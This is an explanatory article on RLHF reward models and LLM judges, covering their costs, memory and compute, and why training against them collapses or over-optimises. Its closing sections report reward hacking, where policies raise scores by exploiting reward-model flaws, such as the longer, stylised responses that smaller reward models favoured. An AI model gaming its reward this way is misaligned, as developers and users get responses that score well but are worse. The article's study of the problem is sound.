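# The cost and instability of reward models and LLM judges in RLHF, and the lighter alternatives

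## What do reward models and LLM judges do in RLHF?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training a language model on people's judgements about which of its responses are better. Developers apply it after pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) across a large body of text. A pre-trained model can continue almost any passage, but its training doesn't favour helpful continuations over rude or false ones. Nobody has a formula for a good answer, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer, and RLHF turns those preferences into a training signal.

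People cannot read every response that a model produces during training, so developers usually have a second model evaluate the responses. This second model may be a reward model, a network trained on preference data to give a response a single numerical score, or an LLM judge, a large language model that grades or compares responses in text. The model being trained is called the policy, the reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the actions, which here are tokens.

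### The classic pipeline

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described the pipeline that later work usually takes as its starting point. OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3, a pre-trained model, into the instruction-following InstructGPT. Human raters preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

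The pipeline begins with supervised fine-tuning. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. The result is a competent but unpolished assistant. It is the policy's starting point, and a frozen copy serves as the reference model, against which the developers measure how far the policy has moved.

The next step is to collect preference pairs, each of which is a prompt with two responses, one marked chosen and the other rejected. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The chosen response suggests an apology, a reason and a new deadline. The rejected one advises the student to say "you were busy" and leave the professor to deal with it. Ouyang and colleagues collected such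 data on 33,000 prompts. To save labour, they had each contractor rank four to nine responses at a time, which yields six to 36 pairs per ranking. The labels are noisy, since any two contractors agreed only about 73% of the time.

The third step trains the reward model on these pairs. Developers take a language model, often the fine-tuned one, and replace the layer that predicts the next token with a small layer that outputs one number. To connect that number to the labels they need an assumption about how scores produce preferences, and the usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model. For a prompt $x$ with a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$, it reads

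$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)} + e^{r(x,y_r)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big),$$

where $r$ is the score and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the chosen response scores 2.0 and the rejected one 1.0, the difference is 1.0 and the predicted preference is $\sigma(1.0)$, or about 73%. Scores of 12.0 and 11.0 give the same 73%. As Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, points out, only differences matter, so a reward model's score has no natural zero and means little by itself.

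Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the label:

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)\big].$$

If the chosen response scores 2.0 and the rejected one 1.0, the loss on that pair is 0.31. With the scores swapped, the loss is 1.31, and the update raises the chosen score relative to the rejected one. The reward models that Ouyang and colleagues trained this way predicted their own labellers' choices about 72% of the time, and those of labellers whose data they had not seen about 70% of the time. That is close to the rate at which the labellers agreed with each other, so the reward models fit their data reasonably well. They were still wrong about more than a quarter of the pairs, and those errors affect every later step that relies on their scores.

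Ouyang and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model even for their 175-billion-parameter policy, partly to save computing power and partly because training a reward model as large as the policy "could be unstable".

### Training against the score

In the last step the policy writes responses to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts for this, with no human labels at all. The goal has two terms:

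$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model. The first term is the expected reward, which is the average score of the policy's current responses. It is the only term that favors higher-scoring responses. The second term is the KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from the reference model's, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

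In practice, developers often subtract the penalty from the reward of each response: $r(x,y) - \beta\,[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)]$. Suppose a response scores 2.0, the policy is now 100 times as likely as the reference model to produce it, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.6, so the penalty is about 0.46 and the reward after the penalty is about 1.54. If $\beta$ were zero, only the score would matter, while a very large $\beta$ would keep the policy close to the reference model.

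*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for penalising the policy when it moves away from the reference model. First, the reward model learned from responses that resemble the reference model's, so its scores are accurate only for similar responses. Second, without the penalty the policy may collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. Keeping the policy where the scores are accurate also guards against over-optimisation, where the score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls.

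Developers use reinforcement learning to maximise this objective because the policy generates text by picking discrete tokens, a step that cannot be differentiated, which rules out ordinary gradient descent through the whole system. The long-standing choice of algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). It samples a batch of rollouts (responses from the policy during training), then raises the probability of those that were better than expected and lowers the probability of those that were worse. It also clips the update to limit how far a single batch can move the policy.

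Judging whether a response did better than expected requires an estimate of its expected reward. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026), a survey, illustrates the problem by asking how one could know whether a reward of 10 is good or bad. PPO gets this estimate from a value model, another network that predicts, at each token, the reward the response will eventually earn. The difference between the actual and predicted reward, called the advantage, drives the update. The value model has to learn alongside the policy because its predictions become outdated as the policy changes.

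One PPO step therefore involves four models. *RPEG* (2026), a paper on engineering such training, breaks the step into six operations: the policy generates rollouts, the reference model computes their probabilities, the reward model scores them, the value model makes its predictions, and then the system updates the policy and the value model.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced, does not use a value model. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the expected reward. The advantage of response $i$ is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four responses score 1, 1, 3 and 3, the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, so the first two get an advantage of −1 and the last two get +1. The saving is considerable because the value model is typically as large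 as the policy, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

| Model in memory | Job during training | Weights | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Generates rollouts and learns from them | Updated | Yes | Yes |
| Reference model | Supplies the baseline for the KL penalty | Frozen | Yes | Yes, if there is a KL penalty |
| Reward model | Scores each rollout | Frozen | Yes | Yes, or a judge or checker |
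| Value model | Predicts the reward in advance | Updated | Yes | No |

GRPO still needs a scorer. If anything, it uses the scorer more than PPO does, since Lambert observes that developers often run it with far more samples per prompt, and each sample needs a score. The exception is training on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as a sum with a known result, which needs no learned scorer. Many developers who train on such tasks also switch off the KL penalty, which removes the reference model too. Programs can't check advice, essays, summaries or most conversation in this way.

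### How an LLM judge differs from a reward model

A reward model processes a prompt and response in a single run through the network, called a forward pass, and returns a number with no explanation. An LLM judge takes grading instructions, the prompt and one or more responses, and generates text, usually some reasoning followed by a verdict. Developers must retrain a reward model on new data to change what it rewards, but they can change a judge's criteria by editing its instructions. The judge may be an off-the-shelf model or one fine-tuned for grading. Lambert finds in *Lecture 7* of his 2026 course that few documented training recipes use fine-tuned judges, since the leading general models already grade well.

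Judges work in two main formats. In pairwise grading, the judge compares two responses to the same prompt. A widely copied pairwise grading prompt, written for the chat benchmark MT-Bench, asks for a short comparison and then a verdict of A, B or a tie, and tells the judge to ignore the order and length of the answers. In pointwise grading, the judge gives one response an absolute score. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) prints a typical template, which asks for a step-by-step analysis and then a whole number from 1 to 10. The guide also describes a variant that supplies a reference answer for factual questions where the judge's own knowledge may be inadequate.

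A pairwise verdict is already a preference label, so it can replace a human one. A pointwise score can serve directly as the reward in PPO or GRPO, but pointwise scoring is harder for the judge because a 7 should mean the same thing for every response. *Open Rubric System* (2026) criticises single-response grading as too sensitive to how the judge calibrates its scores across prompts, and instead compares responses in pairs on each criterion.

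Many developers now give the judge a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that another language model often writes for each prompt. In one of Lambert's examples, a museum curator wants five obscure artefacts for an exhibition, and the rubric has hard rules (exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture and period) and softer principles (clear organisation, engaging language). *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which the judge takes the prompt, the response and one criterion at a time and decides whether or how far the response meets that criterion. The system then adds up the results by weight. Unlike a pairwise label, which records only which response won, the results for each criterion show where a response failed.

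In *ActReview* (2026), which trains a model to write useful peer reviews, the judge scores each requirement from 1 to 5, and the system rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1 before weighting them. For example, if two requirements have weights of 3 and 1 and receive scores of 5 and 3, the rescaled scores are 1 and 0.5, and the reward is (3 × 1 + 1 × 0.5) / 4, or about 0.88. The reward depends on which judge assigns the scores. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model on rubric rewards from five different judges and found that the results varied substantially with the choice of judge alone.

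An LLM judge can replace the reward model and score rollouts during training, or it can label the preference pairs used to train a reward model. Labelling pairs this way is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and its best-known early example is Anthropic's Constitutional AI. In that method, a language model received a prompt, two responses and some principles from a written "constitution", and chose the response that fitted the principles better. The rest of the pipeline was unchanged. Lambert reports that AI labels have since become the default, though frontier companies still value human preference data. He also cites a rule of thumb that human labels are noisy but have little systematic bias, while AI labels have little noise but more systematic bias. Pipelines called RLHF therefore now often use AI labels instead of human ones, and they may still contain a reward model.

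### Offline, online and on-policy data

In the student and professor example, suppose that on Monday a team samples two replies from the fine-tuned model and a labeller marks the polite one as chosen. In offline training, the policy learns from that stored pair and others like it for the whole run, and nobody collects new replies. It may train on the pair on Thursday, when its own replies look quite different. In online training, the policy writes new replies on Thursday, something scores them, and the update uses those scores.

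Data are on-policy if the current version of the policy generated them. Thursday's replies are on-policy on Thursday, while Monday's pair came from the starting model and becomes more off-policy with every update. In practice, PPO commonly takes a few gradient steps on one batch before sampling another, so the batch becomes slightly off-policy, but much less so than a dataset that is months old.

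Offline data come with labels, but online training keeps producing new responses, thousands at a time, faster than human labellers can grade them. The reward model or judge scores these responses by extending a limited set of judgements to them. Ouyang and colleagues could also collect new comparisons on the latest policy and train a new reward model on them, although most of their comparisons came from the supervised models.

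Rafailov and colleagues called RLHF "a complex and often unstable procedure" and pointed to the computation needed to train several models and sample from the policy throughout training. They proposed direct preference optimisation (DPO), an offline loss that trains the policy on preference pairs with no separate reward model. They argued that developers could use it to avoid the instability and extra computation of training against a reward model without losing quality. They supported this with experiments on controlling sentiment, summarising text and single-turn dialogue, using models of up to 6 billion parameters.

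## What do reward models and LLM judges cost?

The computation that Rafailov and colleagues hoped to avoid is only part of a scorer's cost. Developers also pay for preference labels and for training the reward model or judge. While the policy trains, they need memory to hold the scorer and computing time to run it on every rollout. These costs depend mostly on whether people or language models supply the labels and whether the scorer returns a number or writes text.

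### Preference labels

Human annotators charge roughly by how much they have to read. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), a comparison of human and AI feedback, estimated that a person's label for one preference between summaries of a Reddit post cost about $0.67, based on about 304 words at Google Cloud's annotation price of about $0.11 per 50 words. GPT-4 could produce the same label for about $0.06. The estimate leaves out annotator training, the higher price of experts and the work of setting up the AI labeller.

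Other estimates cover different tasks. *HRLAIF* (2024) priced having three annotators compare each pair of chatbot responses. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) gathered general estimates of the cost of annotating one training example. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), crowdworkers and GPT-5.2 both checked TikTok comments for hate speech, a much quicker task than comparing two long answers.

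| Source | Task | Human price | AI price |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RLAIF vs. RLHF* | Compare two summaries | $0.67 | $0.06 |
| *HRLAIF* | Compare chatbot responses | ¥6.3 per pair | ¥0.32 per prompt with nine responses |
| *Balancing the Budget* | Annotate one example | $0.50–1.00 | $0.001–0.01 |
| *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* | Classify one comment | $0.083 | $0.001 |

Human labels are expensive at the scale of a commercial model. Meta used about a million human preference pairs for Llama 2, its 2023 model. *The Economics of Alignment*, a blog post, estimates that they cost between $300,000 and $670,000, at $0.30 to $0.67 each, before project management and quality control. Meta's actual bill may have been quite different. The price per pair falls when labellers rank several responses at once, as they did for InstructGPT. A labeller who ranks nine responses reads nine texts and produces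 36 pairs, which would take 72 readings to label separately.

AI labels cost far less than human labels, but they can be too inaccurate to be worth buying. In *HRLAIF*, the basic AI labeller was markedly less accurate on problem-solving prompts than on open questions. A more careful, multi-stage procedure raised overall accuracy by 9.75% and the price per prompt from ¥0.32 to ¥0.35. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) used HH-RLHF, a public set of preferences about helpful and harmless dialogue, to train one model with DPO on GPT-4o's labels and another on human labels. The model trained on human labels won 55.7% of comparisons against the fine-tuned model that both had started from. The model trained on GPT-4o's labels won 49.2%, which was no improvement over that starting model.

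Their own method uses human labels only where the AI labels are likely to be wrong. GPT-4o labels everything, and the researchers train a reward model on the result. They then sort the pairs by how strongly the reward model's scores support each label. Where the scores contradict the label, or differ little between the two responses, people relabel some of the pairs, and the researchers train a new reward model on the cleaned data. After several rounds, with human labels on only 6% of the data, the reward model's accuracy reached 89.6%, against 74.7% for GPT-4o's own labels. The resulting DPO model won 58.1% of its comparisons, more than the model trained entirely on human labels. The method needs fewer human labels but repeated reward-model training, and the researchers advise against very small batches of labels because each extra round takes more GPU time and means waiting for the annotators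 again.

*Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* (2024) has the reward model label most of its own training data. People label 15% of the examples, which lowers the average cost per example from $0.67 to about $0.10. To get more informative pairs to label, *PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) generates responses by mixing the current policy with the reference model. This cut both annotation and computing costs by over 40% when preference collection alternated with DPO training. Those experiments used a reward model in place of human annotators, so the saving with real people is still uncertain.

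DPO doesn't remove the cost of labels, since it needs preference pairs too.

### Training the scorer

Training a reward model costs little compared with human labels. *Balancing the Budget* fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 10,000 maths problems in about an hour on a GPU that rented for $1.75 an hour, or less than 0.02 cents per example. It used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. At that rate, a pass over the two million responses in a million preference pairs would cost about $350. Longer dialogues and full fine-tuning would cost more, but even ten times as much would be under 1% of the upper estimate for Llama 2's labels.

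Judges that write out their reasoning take more work to train. In *REAL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach judges to predict numerical grades, and reported the computing time for both their method and an earlier open judge, Prometheus 2. The dollar figures below use a rate of about $4.10 per GPU-hour, based on the Amazon price that *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* quotes for a machine with eight A100 GPUs.

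| Judge | Parameters | GPU-hours (A100) | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAL | 7 billion | 100 | $410 |
| REAL | 32 billion | 500 | $2,050 |
| Prometheus 2 | 7 billion | 800 | $3,280 |

The Prometheus 2 figure is higher partly because its developers trained it for both pairwise and pointwise grading, on GPUs with half as much memory. None of the figures covers producing the training data. Zhang and colleagues used about 100,000 graded responses from a dataset built for the first Prometheus judge with the help of a proprietary model.

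*SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter judge for computer-use agents, which are models that operate software by clicking and typing. Training took 41 hours on eight GPUs, or 328 GPU-hours. That doesn't include the time two larger models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini-3.0-Flash, first spent judging about 11,000 recorded task attempts so that the small judge could learn from their outputs.

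A developer who uses an off-the-shelf model as the judge doesn't pay for labels or training, but running the judge usually costs more.

### Holding the scorer in memory

Training a model takes far more memory than running it. In a standard set-up, each trained parameter needs about 16 bytes: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, and 12 for the optimiser, which keeps a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages of past gradients. A frozen parameter needs only the 2 bytes for its weight. An 8-billion-parameter model therefore takes about 128 GB to train and 16 GB if frozen.

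| Method, with an 8B policy | Trained models | Frozen models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, 8B reward model | Policy and value model: 256 GB | Reference and reward models: 32 GB | 288 GB |
| GRPO, 8B reward model | Policy: 128 GB | Reference and reward models: 32 GB | 160 GB |
| GRPO, 72B reward model | Policy: 128 GB | Reference and reward models: 160 GB | 288 GB |
| DPO | Policy: 128 GB | Reference model: 16 GB | 144 GB |

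DPO needs half the memory of PPO because it uses neither a value model nor a reward model, and Feng and colleagues make the usual case for DPO on these grounds. However, of the 144 GB that DPO saves, 128 GB comes from dropping the value model and only 16 GB from dropping the reward model. DPO needs just 10% less memory than GRPO with an 8B reward model.

But a frozen 72B reward model takes 144 GB, as much as the whole DPO set-up, and cancels out all the memory that GRPO saved by dropping the value model. The scorer also accounts for a larger share of memory in LoRA training, where the policy's original weights are frozen and can double as the reference model. The policy then needs little more than 16 GB, so a separate 8B reward model nearly doubles the total.

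These totals are minimums because they leave out the working memory for generating text and the activations, which are the intermediate results a network keeps while it computes an update. Zhang and colleagues report that training a 7B judge filled about 55% of the memory on eight 80 GB GPUs, or about 350 GB. At 16 bytes per parameter, the model accounts for only 112 GB of that.

Developers can fit a large scorer into less memory by storing its weights at lower precision. GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model often used as a judge, has 116.8 billion parameters and would need about 234 GB at 2 bytes each, but OpenAI released most of its weights at roughly 4 bits each, so it fits on one 80 GB GPU. The policy and the judge can also take turns in GPU memory. *G-Core* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a training system at the Chinese company Tencent that moves the policy out of GPU memory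 once it has finished generating and loads the judge in its place. Swapping a 32B model takes 30 to 60 seconds, compared with tens of minutes for generation and training. Developers can also send the responses to a judge on another company's servers, which uses none of their own memory but adds a charge for every token.

### Running the scorer on every rollout

Suppose a training run uses 128 prompts per step, samples eight rollouts for each and lasts 800 steps. The scorer must then grade 128 × 8 × 800 = 819,200 responses.

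A reward model can do this scoring cheaply. In *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs*, one A100 processed 1,530 examples in three minutes, for about $0.00013 each. At that speed, scoring for the whole run takes about 27 GPU-hours and costs about $110.

An LLM judge has to write its verdicts. If it writes 1,000 tokens about each response, it generates about 819 million tokens over the run. If the policy's responses also average 1,000 tokens, the judge doubles the amount of text the run generates.

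The grading format can multiply the number of judgements further. Eight responses to one prompt form 28 different pairs, so comparing all of them takes 128 × 28 × 800 judgements, or about 2.87 million. Judges can favour whichever response comes first, and showing every pair in both orders to cancel out this bias doubles the total. Grading each response separately on every criterion of a rubric, with 7.5 criteria on average, takes about 6.1 million judgements.

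The table uses the two output prices that Wan and colleagues used to compare judges. An open model of about 9 billion parameters costs $0.20 per million tokens, and GPT-5 mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, costs $2.00.

| Grading method | Judgements | Tokens at 1,000 each | 9B open model | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One score per response | 819,200 | 0.82 billion | $164 | $1,638 |
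| All pairs in each group | 2,867,200 | 2.87 billion | $573 | $5,734 |
| 7.5 criteria per response | 6,144,000 | 6.14 billion | $1,229 | $12,288 |

The last row is probably too high for many rubrics. A verdict on one narrow criterion may need only 100 tokens, which would bring the total below the first row's, and a developer can ask for all the criteria in one call. But the table omits the judge's input tokens. Including 2,000 tokens of instructions, prompt and response per judgement adds about $66 to the first row for the open model and $410 for GPT-5 mini. Servers can reduce this cost by storing the processed form of text shared between requests, such as a response that the judge grades against one criterion at a time.

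Long tasks cost more to judge. A computer-use agent may produce dozens of screenshots, and a judge that processes them all at once needs a very large input. The judge in *SeekJudge* first summarizes every step in a few lines of text, then looks up individual screenshots when the text isn't enough. For an attempt with 52 images, its largest single request was about 12,000 tokens, while two competing judges needed about 48,000 and 80,000. Wan and colleagues compared costs on 43 such attempts. Their judge was the cheapest at every length, and Codex, a commercial agent running on GPT-5.5, cost at least about a hundred times as much.

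Repeating each judgement also adds compute, and it may not make the grades much more accurate. Zhang and colleagues averaged ten grades per response from their trained 7B judge, and the correlation with the true scores rose only from 0.679 to 0.681. Generating ten grades would take about ten times as much compute as generating one.

### Does scoring cost more than generating?

Generating responses and training the policy often take more compute time than scoring, which is a reason to worry less about the scorer's overhead. The policy generates a response one token at a time, while a reward model processes the finished response in a single pass. The training system then also updates the policy. Wu and colleagues name generation and the policy's training passes as the main bottlenecks in RLHF.

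An 8B reward model adds roughly 20% to the computation needed to train an 8B policy with GRPO. By a common rule of thumb, running a model takes two operations per parameter for each token, and training it takes six. Each token therefore takes 16 billion operations to generate, 16 billion to run through the reference model and 48 billion for the update, or 80 billion in all. The reward model adds another 16 billion. It adds a smaller percentage to the running time, because GPUs process a finished text much more efficiently than they generate a new one.

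But a 72B reward model adds 144 billion operations per token, nearly twice as many as everything else combined. An LLM judge also needs more than a single pass, because it has to write out its verdict. Researchers at Meta and Yale gave their judges as many GPU nodes as they gave the policy. So the objection holds for a reward model about the size of the policy or smaller, but it is much weaker for a large reward model or a judge that reasons at length.

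### Waiting for the verdicts

The policy can't learn from a response until the score arrives, so a slow scorer leaves expensive hardware idle. The added time is easiest to see in comparisons of the same training with and without a judge. Wang, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization*, trained models to answer questions by searching a copy of Wikipedia. Ordinary GRPO needed no reward model or judge, because a program could check the answers. The researchers then added GPT-OSS-120B to judge the individual searches. It checked whether each search had found something new and relevant and whether the reasoning behind it was sound. The policy learned more from the searches that passed both tests.

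Training took 8.8 hours on four GPUs without the judge and 11.7 hours on five GPUs with it. Wang and colleagues consider this increase of about 33% in elapsed time manageable. GPU-hours rose by about 66%, from 35.2 to 58.5, because the judge occupied a fifth GPU for the whole run and the other four ran for longer. The judge raised an 8B policy's average score on a set of hard questions from 29.88 to 31.38.

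Engineers can shorten the wait by starting to judge before the rollout ends. Computer-use agents suit this approach because the policy's GPUs sit idle while the software carries out a click or loads a page. Wan and colleagues use those gaps to turn each new screenshot into text, so only the final verdict has to wait until the attempt ends. They trained the same policy with and without the overlap and measured the time per interaction round, which is one action by the policy and the environment's reaction.

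| Scheduling | Total time per round | Part outside the policy's and environment's own work |
|---|---|---|
| Judge after the attempt ends | 58.5 s | 18.3 s |
| Judge during the attempt | 48.8 s | 7.9 s |

Most of the time in the last column is spent waiting for the judge. The overlap cut this wait by more than half, but the judge still did the same amount of computation because it had to process every screenshot and write every verdict. Running the judge this way requires almost no extra resources if the GPUs would otherwise have been idle. If they are already busy generating text, the judge needs more GPUs or slows down the policy.

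GPUs also sit idle during ordinary text generation, because a few very long responses hold up the rest of the batch. A judge could grade the shorter responses in the meantime, but only if both models are in memory. *G-Core* therefore has a second mode, which divides the GPUs between policy and judge during generation and scoring, then uses all of them for training. This mode is most useful when developers replace prompts whose responses all earned the same reward, since those prompts provide no training signal for GRPO. Each round of replacements would otherwise require another swap between the two models. The best split changes during training as responses and verdicts get longer, so the system monitors how busy the GPUs are and moves them to whichever model needs more.

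Some systems also let the policy start on its next batch while the judge and the training step are still processing the last one. This hides more of the delay, but the new responses then come from a slightly outdated policy. Wu and colleagues warn that training on these responses can worsen the result, and find that many engineers consider the trade-off an added burden.

### One-off and recurring costs

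Developers can reuse preference labels and a trained scorer, but every run needs memory and compute for scoring. Wan and colleagues used one trained judge for six combinations of policy and task domain. Each run took about a day on eight GPUs, or roughly 190 GPU-hours. Training the judge took 328 GPU-hours on a cheaper type of GPU, or about 55 per run when spread over the six runs.

Developers repeat runs to try out settings and fix mistakes, which multiplies the cost. Twenty runs of the earlier example would cost about $2,200 to score with the small reward model, or about $115,000 if GPT-5 mini compared every pair, counting only output tokens. Interconnects' *Evaluations*, a 2024 newsletter post, put one run of AlpacaEval, a benchmark that uses an LLM judge, at $5 to $15. It said even this could be difficult for academic groups, many of which have free computing credits but little money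 for commercial models.

A reward model trained on human labels, by contrast, costs much more to set up than to run. If a million labels cost $670,000 and scoring one run costs $110, developers could do about 6,000 runs before the scoring cost as much as the labels. This assumes the reward model stays accurate for all those runs, but developers may have to buy new labels as the policy moves away from the responses the labellers compared.

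## Why can training against a reward model become unstable?

Training can go wrong in two ways within a single run, even if the reward model stays the same. In numerical collapse, the updates become so noisy that the policy breaks down and its scores fall. It may repeat itself or write until it hits the length limit. In over-optimisation, the run looks healthy because the reward rises smoothly, but past some point the responses get worse.

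Collapse comes from noise in the updates, and developers can often prevent it by limiting how much any one response affects each update. Smoother updates don't correct the mistakes in what the reward model rewards, which cause over-optimisation, and may give the policy more time to exploit them. Collapse is visible in the training logs, but detecting over-optimisation requires a separate measure of quality, such as human ratings.

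### How a run collapses

The Bradley–Terry loss puts no limit on the scores. It keeps falling as the gap between the chosen and rejected responses' scores widens, from about 0.007 at a gap of 5 to about 0.00005 at a gap of 10, so training always favors a wider gap. Most responses still get moderate scores, but an unusual one can score far outside the normal range.

Suppose GRPO samples eight responses to one prompt. Seven are ordinary and score from 0.4 to 1.6 in steps of 0.2. The eighth is garbled, but the reward model gives it a 9.

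| Response | Score | Advantage if the garbled response is left out | Advantage with all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst ordinary response | 0.4 | −1.50 | −0.60 |
| Best ordinary response | 1.6 | +1.50 | −0.15 |
| Garbled response | 9.0 | – | +2.62 |

The update now pushes the policy towards the garbled response and away from all the others, including the best one. It also barely distinguishes good ordinary responses from bad ones. As the policy's responses get stranger, the reward model's scores become less reliable, which produces more outliers. This feedback loop can make training increasingly unstable.

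*Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee et al., 2025), a report on training reasoning models at NVIDIA, describes three changes that help when a run shows signs of early collapse. The first is to add a KL penalty, which requires keeping a reference model in memory and slows the policy's movement away from its starting point, whether that movement is good or bad.

Another remedy is reward shaping, which transforms the scores before the policy learns from them. For each group of responses, Wang and colleagues subtract the mean, divide by the standard deviation and apply the tanh function, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. In the example, tanh reduces the garbled response's value from 2.62 to 0.99, but only moves the worst ordinary response's from −0.60 to −0.54. The garbled response still ranks first, so shaping limits the damage from a wrong score without correcting it. It also shrinks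 real differences between good and excellent responses.

The last change is to how training averages the loss. A token-level loss gives every token in the batch equal weight, so a 4,000-token response counts ten times as much as a 400-token one. A sequence-level loss averages over each response first, so the two responses count equally. Wang and colleagues found that switching to the sequence-level loss limited large increases in response length and made training more stable. However, it gives each token of a long response less weight, and developers usually recommend the token-level loss for models that reason at length.

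Prompts unlike those in the reward model's training data also often made the runs unstable or caused them to collapse, so Wang and colleagues used only prompts from that data. They left out mathematics, where the reward model was less reliable than a program that checks answers. In an early experiment, including maths prompts had lowered accuracy on AIME25, a set of competition problems, by 2%. Restricting the prompts makes training safer, but the policy then gets no preference training on kinds of request the reward model hasn't seen.

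### Does a larger reward model make training steadier?

Wang and colleagues trained reward models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters on 82,000 preference pairs, then used each one to train the same 7B policy with the same recipe. The reward models scored between 92.0 and 95.2 on RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model prefers the better of two responses, and the larger models scored higher. The resulting policies differed more than one would expect from those scores.

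The policy raised its reward under the 7B reward model by writing longer responses. The smaller reward models had learned to weight a response's style more heavily than its overall quality. Response length stayed much more stable with the 72B model, which also produced the highest score on ArenaHard, a chat benchmark with an LLM judge, after adjusting for style features such as length. Accuracy on AIME25 was about 3% higher with the 72B reward model than with the 7B one, while coding results differed by less than 1%.

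Each run used the same policy, so this comparison isolates the effect of the reward model. Wang and colleagues also tested the stabilising changes with the 7B reward model and the same 7B policy. The table gives the step of the best checkpoint before the run collapsed.

| Settings with the 7B reward model | Steps | ArenaHard | ArenaHard, adjusted for style | AIME25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, token-level loss | 350 | 46.63 | 43.05 | 52.55 |
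| KL penalty, sequence-level loss | 550 | 48.71 | 46.60 | 53.23 |
| KL penalty, sequence-level loss, reward shaping | 950 | 50.78 | 45.76 | 51.20 |

The sequence-level loss and reward shaping together extended stable training from 350 to 950 steps. The first 200 extra steps improved every score in the table. The next 400, which came with reward shaping, raised the ordinary ArenaHard score but slightly lowered the style-adjusted one, and lowered the AIME25 score by two points. The policy may have spent much of that extra time learning the style that the reward model scores highly, in which case preventing collapse just allowed more over-optimisation.

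A run with the 72B reward model didn't need these changes. Without them, its best checkpoint came at step 600 and scored 91.04 on ArenaHard and 75.03 on AIME25. With all three changes, the best checkpoint came at step 500 and scored 90.03 and 73.80. However, this test used a different, stronger 8B policy, so it can't show that the larger reward model made the changes unnecessary. The evidence on reward model size comes from the runs that shared a policy.

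The 72B reward model costs more than the 7B one mostly because of hardware, since it needs about ten times as much memory and about ten times as much computation for each response.

OpenAI had reached what looks like the opposite conclusion when it chose a 6B reward model for InstructGPT, partly because training a 175B one could be unstable. In an appendix, Ouyang and colleagues add that 175B reward models could potentially predict preferences better, but the instability made them a worse starting point for PPO's value model, which they initialised from the reward model. In preliminary experiments, the 6B reward models trained stably across a wide range of learning rates and produced equally strong policies.

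Ouyang and colleagues had trouble training the large reward model, while Wang and colleagues measured what happened when a policy trained against a finished reward model. The NVIDIA researchers used GRPO, which has no value model, so they also avoided one of OpenAI's two problems.

### How over-optimisation develops

A more stable run can still end with a worse policy if the policy raises its score by exploiting the reward model's mistakes, which researchers often call reward hacking. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the classic measurements. Measuring true quality throughout training would have required a huge number of human labels, so the researchers used a 6B-parameter "gold" reward model in place of people. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters,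 on those labels. Finally, they optimised policies against a small reward model and used the gold model to check whether the responses had improved.

They compared two ways of optimising. In best-of-n sampling, the policy's weights stay fixed, and the system generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, PPO changes the policy itself. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. The gold score, measured from a starting value of zero, followed these curves:

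$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

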